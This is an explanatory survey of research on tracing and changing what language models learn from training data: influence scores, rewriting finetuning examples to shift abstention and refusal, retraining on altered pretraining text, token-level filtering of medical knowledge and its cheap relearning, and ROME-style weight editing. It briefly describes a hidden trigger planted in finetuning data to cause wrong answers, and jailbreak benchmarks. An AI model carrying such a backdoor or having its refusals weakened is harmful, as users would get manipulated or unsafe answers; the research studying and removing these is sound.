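Gradient-based methods don't always solve the problem of different wording. *Select or Project?* (2026) used gradients to pick the right training example out of five. This worked 99.3% of the time for paraphrases of the example, but only 21.8% of the time when the model had written a new response to the paraphrased prompt, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing.

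Grosse and colleagues sometimes chose candidates by word matching first, which makes gradient scoring practical for a large collection. But word matching misses influential documents that share no distinctive words with the query.

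## Rewriting the fine-tuning examples that most affect a behavior

Once a developer knows which training examples affect a behavior, they can delete those examples, give them more weight, or rewrite them. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests all three on the same examples. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had no reliable effect on the model's behavior, but replacing their responses shifted it in either direction.

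The behaviour was abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, such as when artificial intelligence will take over the world. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on such questions. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and finetuning models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average.

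### Choosing and changing 1,600 examples

Luo and colleagues used four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and 64,000 finetuning examples from a public collection called Tülu 3. Each example is an instruction with a response. The experiment had four steps:

1. Collect 300 unanswerable questions, each with a one-sentence refusal to answer. The target is the average log-probability of these refusals.
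2. Use EK-FAC to estimate each finetuning example's influence on the target.
3. Select the 1,600 examples with the highest scores, which should encourage abstention, and the 1,600 with the lowest, which should discourage it. Each group is 2.5% of the data.
4. Change one group and finetune the original model again, with the data in the same order.

In one high-scoring example, the user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response is that a fictional character doesn't have one. In a low-scoring example, the user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the response is a confident comparison.

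There were four ways to change a group:

- Deletion removes the examples.
- Upweighting makes their loss count double.
- Aligned rewriting keeps each instruction but replaces the response with one of 80 stock refusals.
- Opposed rewriting replaces it with one of 20 stock statements of compliance, such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request."

Luo and colleagues made the same changes to randomly chosen groups of the same size. They then gave the models questions from AbstentionBench, and another language model judged whether each response was an abstention. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.

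### Deleting examples or doubling their weight

The influence scores did not reliably predict how these changes would affect recall in any of the four models. Upweighting the highest-scoring examples or deleting the lowest-scoring ones should have raised recall, and the reverse should have lowered it. Instead, the effects were unstable during training, sometimes went in the wrong direction, and were no more reliable than the effects of changing random examples.

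Making the intervention stronger didn't help. Luo and colleagues varied the weight and found no steady relationship with recall. They also changed 800, 1,600 or 3,200 examples, and in several cases changing more examples moved recall further in the wrong direction.

This fits the doubts that Li and colleagues raised about influence functions and the results of Rosser and Lee in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. Rosser and Lee finetuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, such as using bold text and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% of examples that an attribution method ranked highest and trained again. This generally worked no better than removing random examples, except for refusing harmful requests. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your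 feelings are valid", yet removing the top-ranked 10% didn't make the model say it less.

Deletion can work when a small, distinct set of examples teaches the behaviour. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, finetuned Qwen3-8B on science questions that included a hidden trigger for wrong answers. The trigger worked 80.9% of the time, but about 5% after they removed the 10% of examples that their best method ranked highest and retrained the model. *Concept Influence* also uses attribution scores to filter narrow datasets, such as bad medical advice, that make a model misaligned. Deletion is less suited to broad habits, which a model may learn from thousands of examples or have before finetuning begins. Rosser and Lee found that training on coding problems alone brought out most of the behaviours they had tried to remove.

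### Giving the same examples new responses

Rewriting had much larger effects. The table shows abstention recall after aligned rewriting.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
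| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

The random column is a control, since 1,600 added refusals might make any model abstain more. Placing the refusals on randomly chosen examples raised recall by at most 5.5 percentage points. Placing them on the better of the two influence-selected groups raised it by another 10 to 16 points.

Opposed rewriting lowered recall, again by more than the same change to random examples. Both effects lasted through training and generally grew with the number of rewritten examples. Rewriting the highest-scoring examples often caused a large early shift that then faded, while the effect of rewriting the lowest-scoring ones tended to build up more slowly.

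In Gemma3-4B, rewriting the lowest-scoring examples had barely more effect than rewriting random ones, while rewriting the highest-scoring examples had a far larger effect. About 12 to 15% of Gemma's lowest-scoring group was also in the highest-scoring group of each other model, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance. So some examples estimated to discourage abstention in Gemma are estimated to encourage it in other models. This may explain why Gemma's result is reversed, but it's only one model.

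The rankings still transferred fairly well. Luo and colleagues used the scores from OLMo2-1B to choose which examples to rewrite for the three other models, and this generally worked much better than rewriting random ones. Reusing one model's scores could save a lot of computation.

### More abstention, but not better judgment

Recall counts only the unanswerable questions, so a model could reach 100% by abstaining on every question. Precision, the share of abstentions that were correct, fell in all eight comparisons with the original models, by between 0.8 and 10.8 points. Overall accuracy in deciding whether to abstain changed by at most 1.4 points in either direction, because the models abstained on more unanswerable questions but also on more questions they should have answered.

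Luo and colleagues emphasize that their method scored higher than random rewriting in every case on F1, which combines precision and recall. But F1 ignores questions that the model answers correctly, so it can rise while accuracy stays the same. I think the results show that rewriting makes models more likely to abstain, but give little evidence that it makes them better at identifying when they should.

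Recall rose most on questions that had no known answer or rested on a false premise, which made up most of the 300 target questions. On questions that left out necessary context, rewriting influence-selected examples often raised recall less than rewriting random ones.

Rewriting examples had little effect on the general abilities of OLMo2-1B, the only model in which Luo and colleagues checked this. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, fell from 38.7% to between 35.5% and 37.1%, but the lowest score came from rewriting random examples. Scores on a test of everyday reasoning changed by at most 0.2 points, and scores on two sets of science questions changed by less than 2 points.

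### Why rewriting doesn't test the influence estimate

An influence score predicts what happens if an example counts slightly more or less with its text unchanged. A new response changes the gradient that the example contributes, so the score for the old response no longer describes it. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, worked out the estimate for replacing an example z with a new version z′:

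effect of rewriting on the target ≈ (I(z′) − I(z)) / N

Here I(z) is the influence score of the old version, I(z′) is the score of the new version, and N is the number of training examples. Rewriting an example amounts to removing the old version and adding the new one. Luo and colleagues ranked the examples by I(z) alone, so the success of rewriting could come entirely from I(z′).

Rewriting the highest-scoring examples as refusals beat rewriting random examples in all four models, although the ranking alone would predict otherwise. Suppose a stock refusal had a score of 2 wherever it was placed. Leaving out the division by N, rewriting an example with a score of −3 would change the target by 5, and rewriting a neutral one would change it by 2. Rewriting an example with a score of 3 would change it by −1, because the refusal would be less useful than the original. The highest-scoring examples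 would then be the worst ones to rewrite.

The most likely explanation is that a refusal has more effect when it answers certain instructions, and that both ends of the ranking contain many such instructions. Luo and colleagues found some support for this when they recalculated the scores with the new responses, keeping the finetuned model fixed. Scores rose at both ends, and the lowest-scoring examples rose most, from negative to positive. A different estimator, which measures how closely two losses move together when the weights vary slightly, also favoured the new responses throughout training.

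Some of that rise is unsurprising because the target answers and the new responses are both short refusals, and Kim and colleagues' work on answer formats shows that gradients depend strongly on a text's form.

The failure of deletion and upweighting is more direct evidence about the estimate, but it doesn't show that EK-FAC calculated the scores badly. The formula describes a tiny change to one example, while the experiment changed 1,600 at once. Li, Zhao and colleagues studied a small image classifier, where they could compute the effects exactly, and found that removing examples and upweighting them by various amounts produced different rankings.

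As Matlin and colleagues point out, a change to the training data can succeed without confirming the explanation that motivated it.

### What influence scores add to the choice of examples

Even if the scores predict the effects of reweighting poorly, using them to choose which examples got new responses worked better than choosing at random. To learn what the scores reflected, Luo and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Examples from both ends of the ranking looked more like unanswerable questions than the average example did, but other examples looked even more like them.

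For opposed rewriting, choosing the most extreme examples worked about as well as choosing by influence score, but it added little for aligned rewriting. Luo and colleagues suggest that many of the extreme examples' responses already declined to answer, so a new refusal made little difference. Choosing by influence score yielded more examples that were relevant to abstention but still had room to change.

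Experiments on OLMo2-1B also compared EK-FAC scores with TRAK, plain products of gradients, gradient size and loss size. EK-FAC scores gave the largest and most lasting effects. Choosing the examples with the largest scores, whether positive or negative, also worked well, which suggests that a score's size is more useful here than its sign.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible conclusion in *Under the Influence* by retraining small models on controlled data. Influential examples were relevant on average, but they didn't always have the property the researchers were looking for.

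There is one setting in which a score for reweighting also says something definite about rewriting. Kong, Shen and Huang (2022), in *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling*, considered classifiers with only two labels. If the model gives an example's current label probability p, then, by the influence estimate,

effect of flipping the label = effect of deleting the example / (1 − p)

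At p = 0.9, flipping the label has ten times the effect of deleting the example, in the same direction, because the new label is the exact opposite of the old one. This rule doesn't apply to written responses, since a stock refusal isn't the opposite of a paragraph about music.

A simpler method, asking a language model to pick out relevant examples, might work just as well as Luo and colleagues' scores, but they didn't compare the two. In a test by Rosser and Lee, the simpler method worked far better than EK-FAC. A model trained on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary ones gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing 6,000 random examples lowered this to 13.9%, removing the examples EK-FAC selected lowered it to 12.2%, and removing those the language model selected lowered it to zero. The test involved deleting examples rather than rewriting them, and the topic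 was easy to recognize, so it doesn't settle which method is better for rewriting.

### Refusing harmful requests

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B, with refusal of harmful requests as the new target behavior. They used nine safety benchmarks, and the table shows four scores, on which higher is meant to be better. WildJailbreak, Do-Anything-Now and HarmBench contain harmful requests, many of them disguised. XSTest checks whether the model refuses harmless requests.

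| Change | Examples | WildJailbreak | Do-Anything-Now | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.2 | 69.3 | 84.1 | 51.6 |
| Aligned rewriting | Highest-scoring | 88.0 | 75.0 | 85.9 | 25.2 |
| Aligned rewriting | Lowest-scoring | 83.1 | 70.0 | 83.8 | 36.8 |
| Aligned rewriting | Random | 79.5 | 67.3 | 84.4 | 50.4 |
| Opposed rewriting | Highest-scoring | 33.4 | 56.7 | 41.6 | 25.2 |
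| Opposed rewriting | Lowest-scoring | 47.1 | 54.7 | 58.4 | 42.0 |
| Opposed rewriting | Random | 34.6 | 52.0 | 63.1 | 44.4 |
| Upweighting | Highest-scoring | 77.9 | 66.0 | 81.6 | 53.6 |
| Upweighting | Lowest-scoring | 78.4 | 65.7 | 86.3 | 54.4 |
| Upweighting | Random | 79.3 | 66.3 | 85.3 | 52.4 |
| Deletion | Highest-scoring | 78.4 | 66.7 | 82.5 | 47.2 |
| Deletion | Lowest-scoring | 78.4 | 67.7 | 82.5 | 51.6 |
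| Deletion | Random | 76.3 | 64.3 | 80.6 | 60.0 |

Deleting or upweighting examples again had little effect. Neither changed a score on the three benchmarks of harmful requests by more than 5 points, and deleting random examples caused the largest drop on each.

Aligned rewriting of the highest-scoring examples raised the WildJailbreak score by almost 9 points, while rewriting random examples hardly changed it. The evidence for influence-based selection is weaker for opposed rewriting. Rewriting random examples did the most damage on Do-Anything-Now and nearly the most on WildJailbreak, although rewriting the highest-scoring examples did far more on HarmBench. Teaching a model to comply with requests may weaken its refusals regardless of which examples contain the compliant responses.

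Aligned rewriting also halved the XSTest score, which Luo and colleagues interpret as more needless refusals. That can't fully explain the XSTest results, because opposed rewriting of the same examples lowered the score to exactly the same level.

### Where changing the examples has less effect

Luo and colleagues say their method best suits behaviours like abstention and refusal, where it is clear what the new response should be. In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used the same mathematics to compute small changes to training examples, with mixed results. The changes made the intended wrong answer more likely in all 2,000 trials on image classifiers, but in language models they usually shifted probabilities only slightly and rarely changed the predicted token.

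Even an obvious rewrite can fail to change a behavior. When Rosser and Lee stripped the bold formatting from their fine-tuning data, the retrained model used bold in as many of its answers as before. They suspect that OLMo 3 had already picked up many such habits from an earlier stage of training, which included similar conversations with an assistant.

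## Altering pretraining text and training again

If a model learned something in pretraining, changing its finetuning data may not undo it. Researchers can instead alter the pretraining text and repeat part of the training. This takes far more compute than calculating influence scores, but it measures the effect that those scores only estimate. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a general method for such experiments and saves compute by repeating only a few hundred training steps.

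### The recipe, using France and Paris

The recipe needs checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at points during its training. Nadkarni and colleagues use OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Suppose the smaller model gets "The capital city of France is" wrong at step 1,500 of its training, but ranks Paris first among the candidate answers at step 2,000. It may have learned this from documents that mention both France and Paris. There are four steps to testing that:

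1. Choose the questions. Select facts that the model first gets right at step 2,000 and keeps getting right until step 10,000, which makes lucky guesses less likely.
2. Match documents to them. Search the text that the model read between steps 1,500 and 2,000 for documents containing both names.
3. Alter those documents. For example, replace each one with an unrelated document of the same length from the next stretch of training text, and leave everything else in its original order.
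4. Retrain. Load the checkpoint from step 1,500, train on the altered text up to step 2,000, and ask the question again.

The checkpoint has to include the optimizer state, the record of past gradients that helps set the size and direction of each step. Without it, the new run would differ from the original for reasons unrelated to France.

The edit can be as small as changing a few words so that the two names no longer appear together. A small edit tests a more precise hypothesis but may have no measurable effect. Replacing whole documents has a larger effect but also removes everything else in them. Nadkarni and colleagues replaced whole documents in their studies of facts and exam questions, and edited words only in their study of pronouns.

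### Names that appear together

The first study used ParaRel, a dataset of facts that each link two names, and tested 62 to 371 facts at a time. Replacing the documents that contained both names of a tested fact changed 0.5 to 4.7% of the documents in a stretch of training. In both models, this lowered accuracy on those facts but barely changed accuracy on others.

But the models still learned many of the facts. Their accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above that of always giving the most common answer for each type of question. Only replacing every document that contained either name stopped the learning completely, and this meant replacing 17 to 44% of the documents and up to 53% of the tokens.

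Nadkarni and colleagues also tried to make the models learn facts sooner by moving documents that contained both names from the next stretch of text to an earlier point in training. Accuracy rose in every case but never reached 100%, although the original model had learned all of these facts by the end of that next stretch.

The specific pair of names seems to matter. Replacing the matched documents with ones about the same type of fact, such as the capitals of other countries, had about the same effect as replacing them with unrelated text.

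### Pronouns near professions

The second study used WinoBias, a set of sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." The task is to identify which profession the pronoun refers to. Nadkarni and colleagues chose sentences that a model got right when the pronoun matched the profession's stereotype and wrong when it didn't. They then found documents mentioning those professions and replaced the stereotyped pronouns with the opposite ones.

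The swaps changed less than 1% of the tokens, yet they narrowed the accuracy gap in both models, for both stereotypically male and stereotypically female professions. The effect was larger in the smaller model. For the larger model, the two groups had only 29 and 18 pairs of sentences, so a few answers could change the result noticeably. The program also swapped pronouns that referred to someone other than the person with the profession, so the study doesn't show which swaps mattered.

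### Documents retrieved for exam questions

Many exam questions contain no pair of names to search for. For these, Nadkarni and colleagues found matching documents using BM25, which compares keywords, and DPR, which compares meanings. They replaced the 1,000 best matches for each question. The table shows accuracy on questions that the models had originally learned to answer during the relevant stretch of training.

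| Model and questions | Unchanged text | BM25 matches replaced | DPR matches replaced | Always the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% | 26.9% |
| 1B, OpenBookQA | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% | 27.6% |
| 1B, SciQ | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% | 25.0% |
| 7B, MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% | 26.9% |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% | 27.6% |
| 7B, SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% | 25.0% |

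The scores in the column for unchanged text are below 100%, even though the original models got all of these questions right. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute the shortfall to small random differences that arise when many processors share the training. They therefore repeated each run three times and compared the altered runs with the runs retrained on unchanged text, not with the original models.

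Replacing BM25's matches always had a larger effect than replacing DPR's. BM25 may have found more relevant documents, but its matches also contained 1.6 to 1.8 times as many tokens, so some of the difference could come from the amount of text replaced.

### What the matched documents don't explain

In all six rows, accuracy stayed well above what a model would get by always giving the most common answer. Current methods of matching documents to questions therefore don't fully account for the models' correct answers.

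The searches may miss documents that state a fact in other words, and they return many that don't state it. GPT-5 judged the top 20 matches for each of the smaller model's questions, and only 10 to 61% contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the dataset and the search. Replacing 2,000 documents per question instead of 1,000 changed the results very little, so any missed documents can't just be a little further down the same lists.

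The model may also have learned part of the fact from earlier text, which the experiment left unchanged. Earlier text alone can't easily explain the ParaRel results, because it was still there when Nadkarni and colleagues replaced every document containing either name, and the models failed to learn the facts.

That result fits better with the models learning from many weak sources. Documents that mention only France, or only Paris, could each help a little. TrackStar's top-ranked passage for Alemayehu Shumye's place of death, which was about a different Alemayehu, may be a similar case. A model could also combine several documents, none of which links the two names. But replacing up to half of the text is a large change, and it might also have made the models forget what they had learned before. Altering the earlier text as well would help separate these explanations.

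### What retraining proves and what it costs

Retraining would reveal an effect even if the theory behind influence scores were wrong. It doesn't show that the altered text was the only cause, and Nadkarni and colleagues don't claim that it was.

The result also depends on when someone tests the model. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 small GPT-2 models from scratch, some of them on a particular 194-token passage that appeared once, early in training. Matched runs were bit-for-bit identical until that point. Fifty steps later, models trained on a passage predicted it better than models trained on a different one in its place. By the end of training, the difference was no longer detectable. For one of the two passages tested this way, the experiment could have detected an effect as large as the earlier one, so the effect had probably faded.

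Nadkarni and colleagues tested their models no more than 500 steps after the first altered document. They changed far more text, so the effects may last longer, but their results apply to an early stage of training, not to the finished models.

Following an effect to the end of training takes a lot of compute. Each of Speck and Shepard's runs took 9.8 hours, for models with about a fiftieth of the parameters of the larger OLMo 2 model. *Train Once, Answer All* spreads the compute across ten experiments by running them all in a single training run of 210 billion tokens. Together, the experiments altered 1.8% of the text. The run reproduced the findings of five earlier studies, and a test for interference between the experiments found very little.

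Experiments like these also need the exact training text in its original order and checkpoints with their optimizer states. Most developers don't publish these, so outside researchers can't repeat part of a commercial model's training. Even OLMo's public checkpoints were too far apart for Nadkarni and colleagues, who had to retrain the smaller model for its first 10,000 steps to get a checkpoint every 500 steps.

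### Filtering single tokens

Developers may want to keep a whole subject out of a model, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. The usual method is to drop every document on the subject before pretraining. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving the closely related field of biology.

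Their argument for working with tokens resembles CATT's finding about evidence within a document. An article on hydroponic farming may mention salmonella in a single sentence. Dropping the article loses the rest of it, while keeping it leaves the medical content in the training text. Only about 23% of the documents in their training text had no medical tokens. About half of the tokens in the documents that their document classifier would have dropped weren't medical.

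Labeling the tokens takes four steps:

1. Run sample documents through Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, and use a sparse autoencoder to break its internal activations into features. Each feature responds to a particular kind of content.
2. Have Claude models describe the features and pick out the medical ones. After the removal of poorly described features, 600 remained.
3. Label a token as medical if it strongly activates at least two of these features. Then extend the label to neighbouring tokens that activate at least one, so that it covers all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".
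4. Train a much smaller classifier on these labels and run it on the full training text, since using Gemma for all of it would cost too much.

The classifier reads the text in both directions, because the words after "virus" may show whether it refers to a disease or a computer program.

Rathi and Radford then tried two ways of filtering medical tokens. Loss masking leaves the tokens in the text as context but excludes them from the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict them. Removal also excludes them from the loss and replaces each one with a placeholder, which hides the content completely but leaves gaps in sentences.

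### Lost and kept abilities

Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with dropping documents by training models with 521 million parameters and filtering between 3 and 50% of the tokens. When both methods gave the same loss on medical papers, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology papers, meaning it did less damage to the models' performance on biology.

In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, both approaches lowered scores on two medical exams to near chance. Token filtering lowered scores more than document filtering on one of these exams and on MMLU's medical questions. It also slightly lowered scores in biology, but not in other non-medical subjects. When asked how adults get botulism, a model trained with loss masking blamed bullying, peer pressure and social media.

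After the same refusal training, the model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. Token removal therefore avoided a possible risk of filtering a subject, that the model becomes harder to train to refuse questions about it. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

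### The effect of scale

Filtering had more effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford measure this by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered model's loss on medical text. To match the largest filtered model, an unfiltered model would need about 1/30 of that model's computation with document filtering, and less than 1/7,000 with token removal.

The second figure, a 7,000-fold difference, is less certain than it looks because it appears to depend on extending the trend beyond the models trained in these experiments. Training computation there grows roughly with the square of model size, so the smallest model, with 61 million parameters, used about 900 times less computation than the largest.

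Filtering also works better when it starts early. In models of up to 521 million parameters, filtering that began 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start.

### Mistakes in the labels

Even the best classifier disagreed with the labels from Gemma's features on about 11% of tokens. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of its decisions, filtering became much less effective, and the first few errors did the most harm.

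A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by filtering more aggressively, which removes nearly all the medical text but also some useful text. Larger models can recover much of the lost ability from the remaining useful text, but aggressive filtering still makes them somewhat worse at everything.

The labels also don't have to be very detailed. Token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents worked only slightly less well. A larger token classifier could outperform the weak classifier that labeled its training data, but a document classifier trained the same way did worse than the weak classifier that labeled its data.

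A classifier selects text by subject rather than influence, so even a perfect one could miss text that improves a model's medical ability without containing any medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford suggest using attribution scores to find such text, but they didn't test this.

### Relearning the filtered subject

Anyone who has a model's weights can finetune it on the missing subject. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text their models needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on medical papers. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a finished model's internal representations of a subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained on filtered documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model. The model trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the one trained with token removal needed 13 times as many.

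By these figures, token removal resists relearning almost nine times as well as document filtering. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found a much smaller advantage of 1.26 to 2.16 times in models with 113 million to 1 billion parameters. The advantage was greatest in the largest model, so model size may explain part of the disagreement, but the study also used different training settings and filtered different amounts of text. Even the largest model needed only 230,000 tokens, about two novels' worth of text, to catch up after token removal.

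Glarou and Jaggi's own method removes the medical documents from the training data and, every 50 training steps, takes one step that makes some of the removed text less likely. Their largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with document filtering alone, but only 0.01% of the number it was pretrained on.

Cheap relearning is a problem for other kinds of models too. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on protein sequences with viral proteins removed. Larger models lost more performance on viral proteins, but finetuning on the removed protein families reversed the loss for at most about $80 of computing time, even in a model with 3 billion parameters.

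## ROME and its successors: writing facts into the weights

A weight edit calculates a change to a small part of a model's weights directly from the new fact, so the model doesn't need retraining. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They built it mainly to test an idea about where language models store facts, and other researchers then developed it into a way of updating those facts.

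### Causal tracing

A language model keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token at every layer. Each layer updates the state in two ways. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward layer processes each token's state by itself. Causal tracing looks for the states that matter most when the model recalls a fact. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the answer is "Seattle", it runs the model three times:

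1. Run the model normally and save every hidden state.
2. Add random noise to the tokens of the subject, "The Space Needle", and record how far the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put one saved state back in its place and record how much of the probability returns.

Meng and colleagues repeated the third run for each state of interest, using 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) already completed correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 of the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 percentage points, almost half of the loss.

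That state occurs surprisingly early, at the word "Needle", before the model has processed "is in downtown", the words that determine which fact is needed. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle layers retrieve many properties of the subject at once, and that attention in later layers copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt.

Feed-forward layers seem to account for most of this effect. Restoring their outputs at the subject's last token, ten layers at a time, recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoring a single feed-forward layer had almost no effect, so the information probably builds up over several layers. There are exceptions to the pattern, such as when the model recalled who makes Windows Media Player and the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the last word of the name.

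### Deriving ROME's update

A feed-forward layer has two tables of weights. The first turns the incoming state into a long list of numbers, and the second, W, turns that list into the layer's output. Meng and colleagues treat the list as a key and the output as the value stored under it. The key for "Space Needle" would retrieve a value that encodes, among other things, the fact that the tower is in Seattle.

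ROME moves the Space Needle to Paris in three steps:

1. Find the key, k. Run the model on "Space Needle" after 50 short random openings, and average the keys at the last token.
2. Find the new value, v. Search for a layer output that makes "Paris" the likely answer, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". The weights stay fixed during this search.
3. Change W so that k retrieves v.

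The last step has an exact solution. Let the columns of K be the keys that the layer already stores, and the columns of V their values. ROME assumes that W is the best least-squares fit to these pairs, which means that

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The new table W′ should fit the old pairs as closely as possible while meeting the condition W′k = v exactly. Adding a Lagrange multiplier Λ for this condition and setting the derivative to zero gives

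W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for KKᵀ, gives the update:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Multiplying both sides by k and using the condition W′k = v then gives

Λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The key covariance, C, measures how the stored keys vary together. ROME estimates it once from Wikipedia text. The update is a rank-one matrix, meaning a single column multiplied by a single row.

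In a toy case, W and C are both the 2×2 identity matrix, the key is (1, 0) and the new value is (0, 1). Before the edit, W maps every key to itself. The denominator is 1, so Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). Multiplying this column by the row (1, 0) and adding the result to W gives a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
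| (0, 1), at right angles to it | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), near it | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The key at right angles to the edited one keeps its value. The nearby key overlaps with the edited one by 0.6, so its value receives 0.6 of the change. If that key belonged to another Seattle landmark, the edit would have shifted that landmark's value part of the way toward Paris.

C⁻¹ controls where such side effects fall. Suppose C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, so that the stored keys vary mostly in the first direction, and the edited key is (0.6, 0.8). With the identity matrix, the key (1, 0) receives 0.6 of the change and (0, 1) receives 0.8. With this C, they receive 0.21 and 1.10, so the update disturbs the common direction less and the rare one more.

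### What a single edit changes

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts, to test their edits. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more likely than the old one. Generalization is the same measure for rephrased prompts, and specificity is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the original answer is still the more likely one. These are the results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 edits, each made separately:

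| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Finetuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Finetuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND, a network trained to predict edits | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Only ROME scored well on all three. In one example, Meng and colleagues edited a model to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The model edited with ROME then wrote that Curie had worked with the physician Joseph Lister, and it still gave physics as the field of Robert Millikan, another physicist. The model edited with MEND also described Millikan as a medical scientist.

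The edit has little effect unless the prompt names the subject, because only the subject's name reliably produces the edited key. A question about Seattle's iconic landmark doesn't name the Space Needle, so an edit to the Space Needle's location has little effect on the answer. Changing the fact in both directions takes two edits. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduces ROME's successor MEMIT, also reports that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits.

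### Locating a fact and choosing where to edit

ROME's success seemed to confirm what causal tracing had found. When Meng and colleagues tried the edit at every layer and at different tokens, it generalized best at the subject's last token in layer 18, close to where the traces were strongest.

But *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found, using CounterFact, that the place where causal tracing locates a fact is a poor guide to which layer to edit. One explanation is that an edit can write a value strong enough to override whatever the other layers contribute, without erasing the old fact. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can control an answer, but not that the layer originally stored it. Meng and colleagues had themselves suggested that any of the middle layers could hold any fact.

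### MEMIT: many facts at once

ROME writes one fact at a time and insists on an exact match. MEMIT writes thousands together and accepts a compromise between new and old. If K₁ and V₁ hold the new keys and values, and K₀ holds the keys to preserve, MEMIT chooses the change Δ that minimizes

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔK₀‖²

The first term is the error on the new facts and the second is the disturbance to the old ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives

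Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

In the toy case, this moves the edited key's value only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5), because the old keys count as much as the new one. In practice, a setting controls how much weight the old keys get. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, so no single layer has to change much. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it changes layers 3 to 8. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports that writing 10,000 facts into this model took about nine hours.

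Maintaining a model also requires adding facts over time, and both methods fail at this. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied edits to GPT-J one after another. The model forgot gradually at first, then broke down suddenly. ROME's edits kept succeeding until the breakdown, which a single bad edit could trigger. With MEMIT, the gradual phase lasted much longer, but not every edit succeeded.

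### AlphaEdit: keeping edits away from stored facts

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) replace MEMIT's compromise with a restriction in *AlphaEdit*. They allow only changes that leave the stored keys' values alone. The method has three steps:

1. Collect keys from about 100,000 facts in Wikipedia, as MEMIT does, and find the directions in which these keys have almost no component. Together, these directions form the null space.
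2. Build a matrix P that projects any change onto the null space, so that ΔPK₀ = 0. Adding ΔP to W then leaves the value of every stored key as it was.
3. Find the change of this form that best fits the new facts, with one penalty for large changes and another for disturbing earlier edits.

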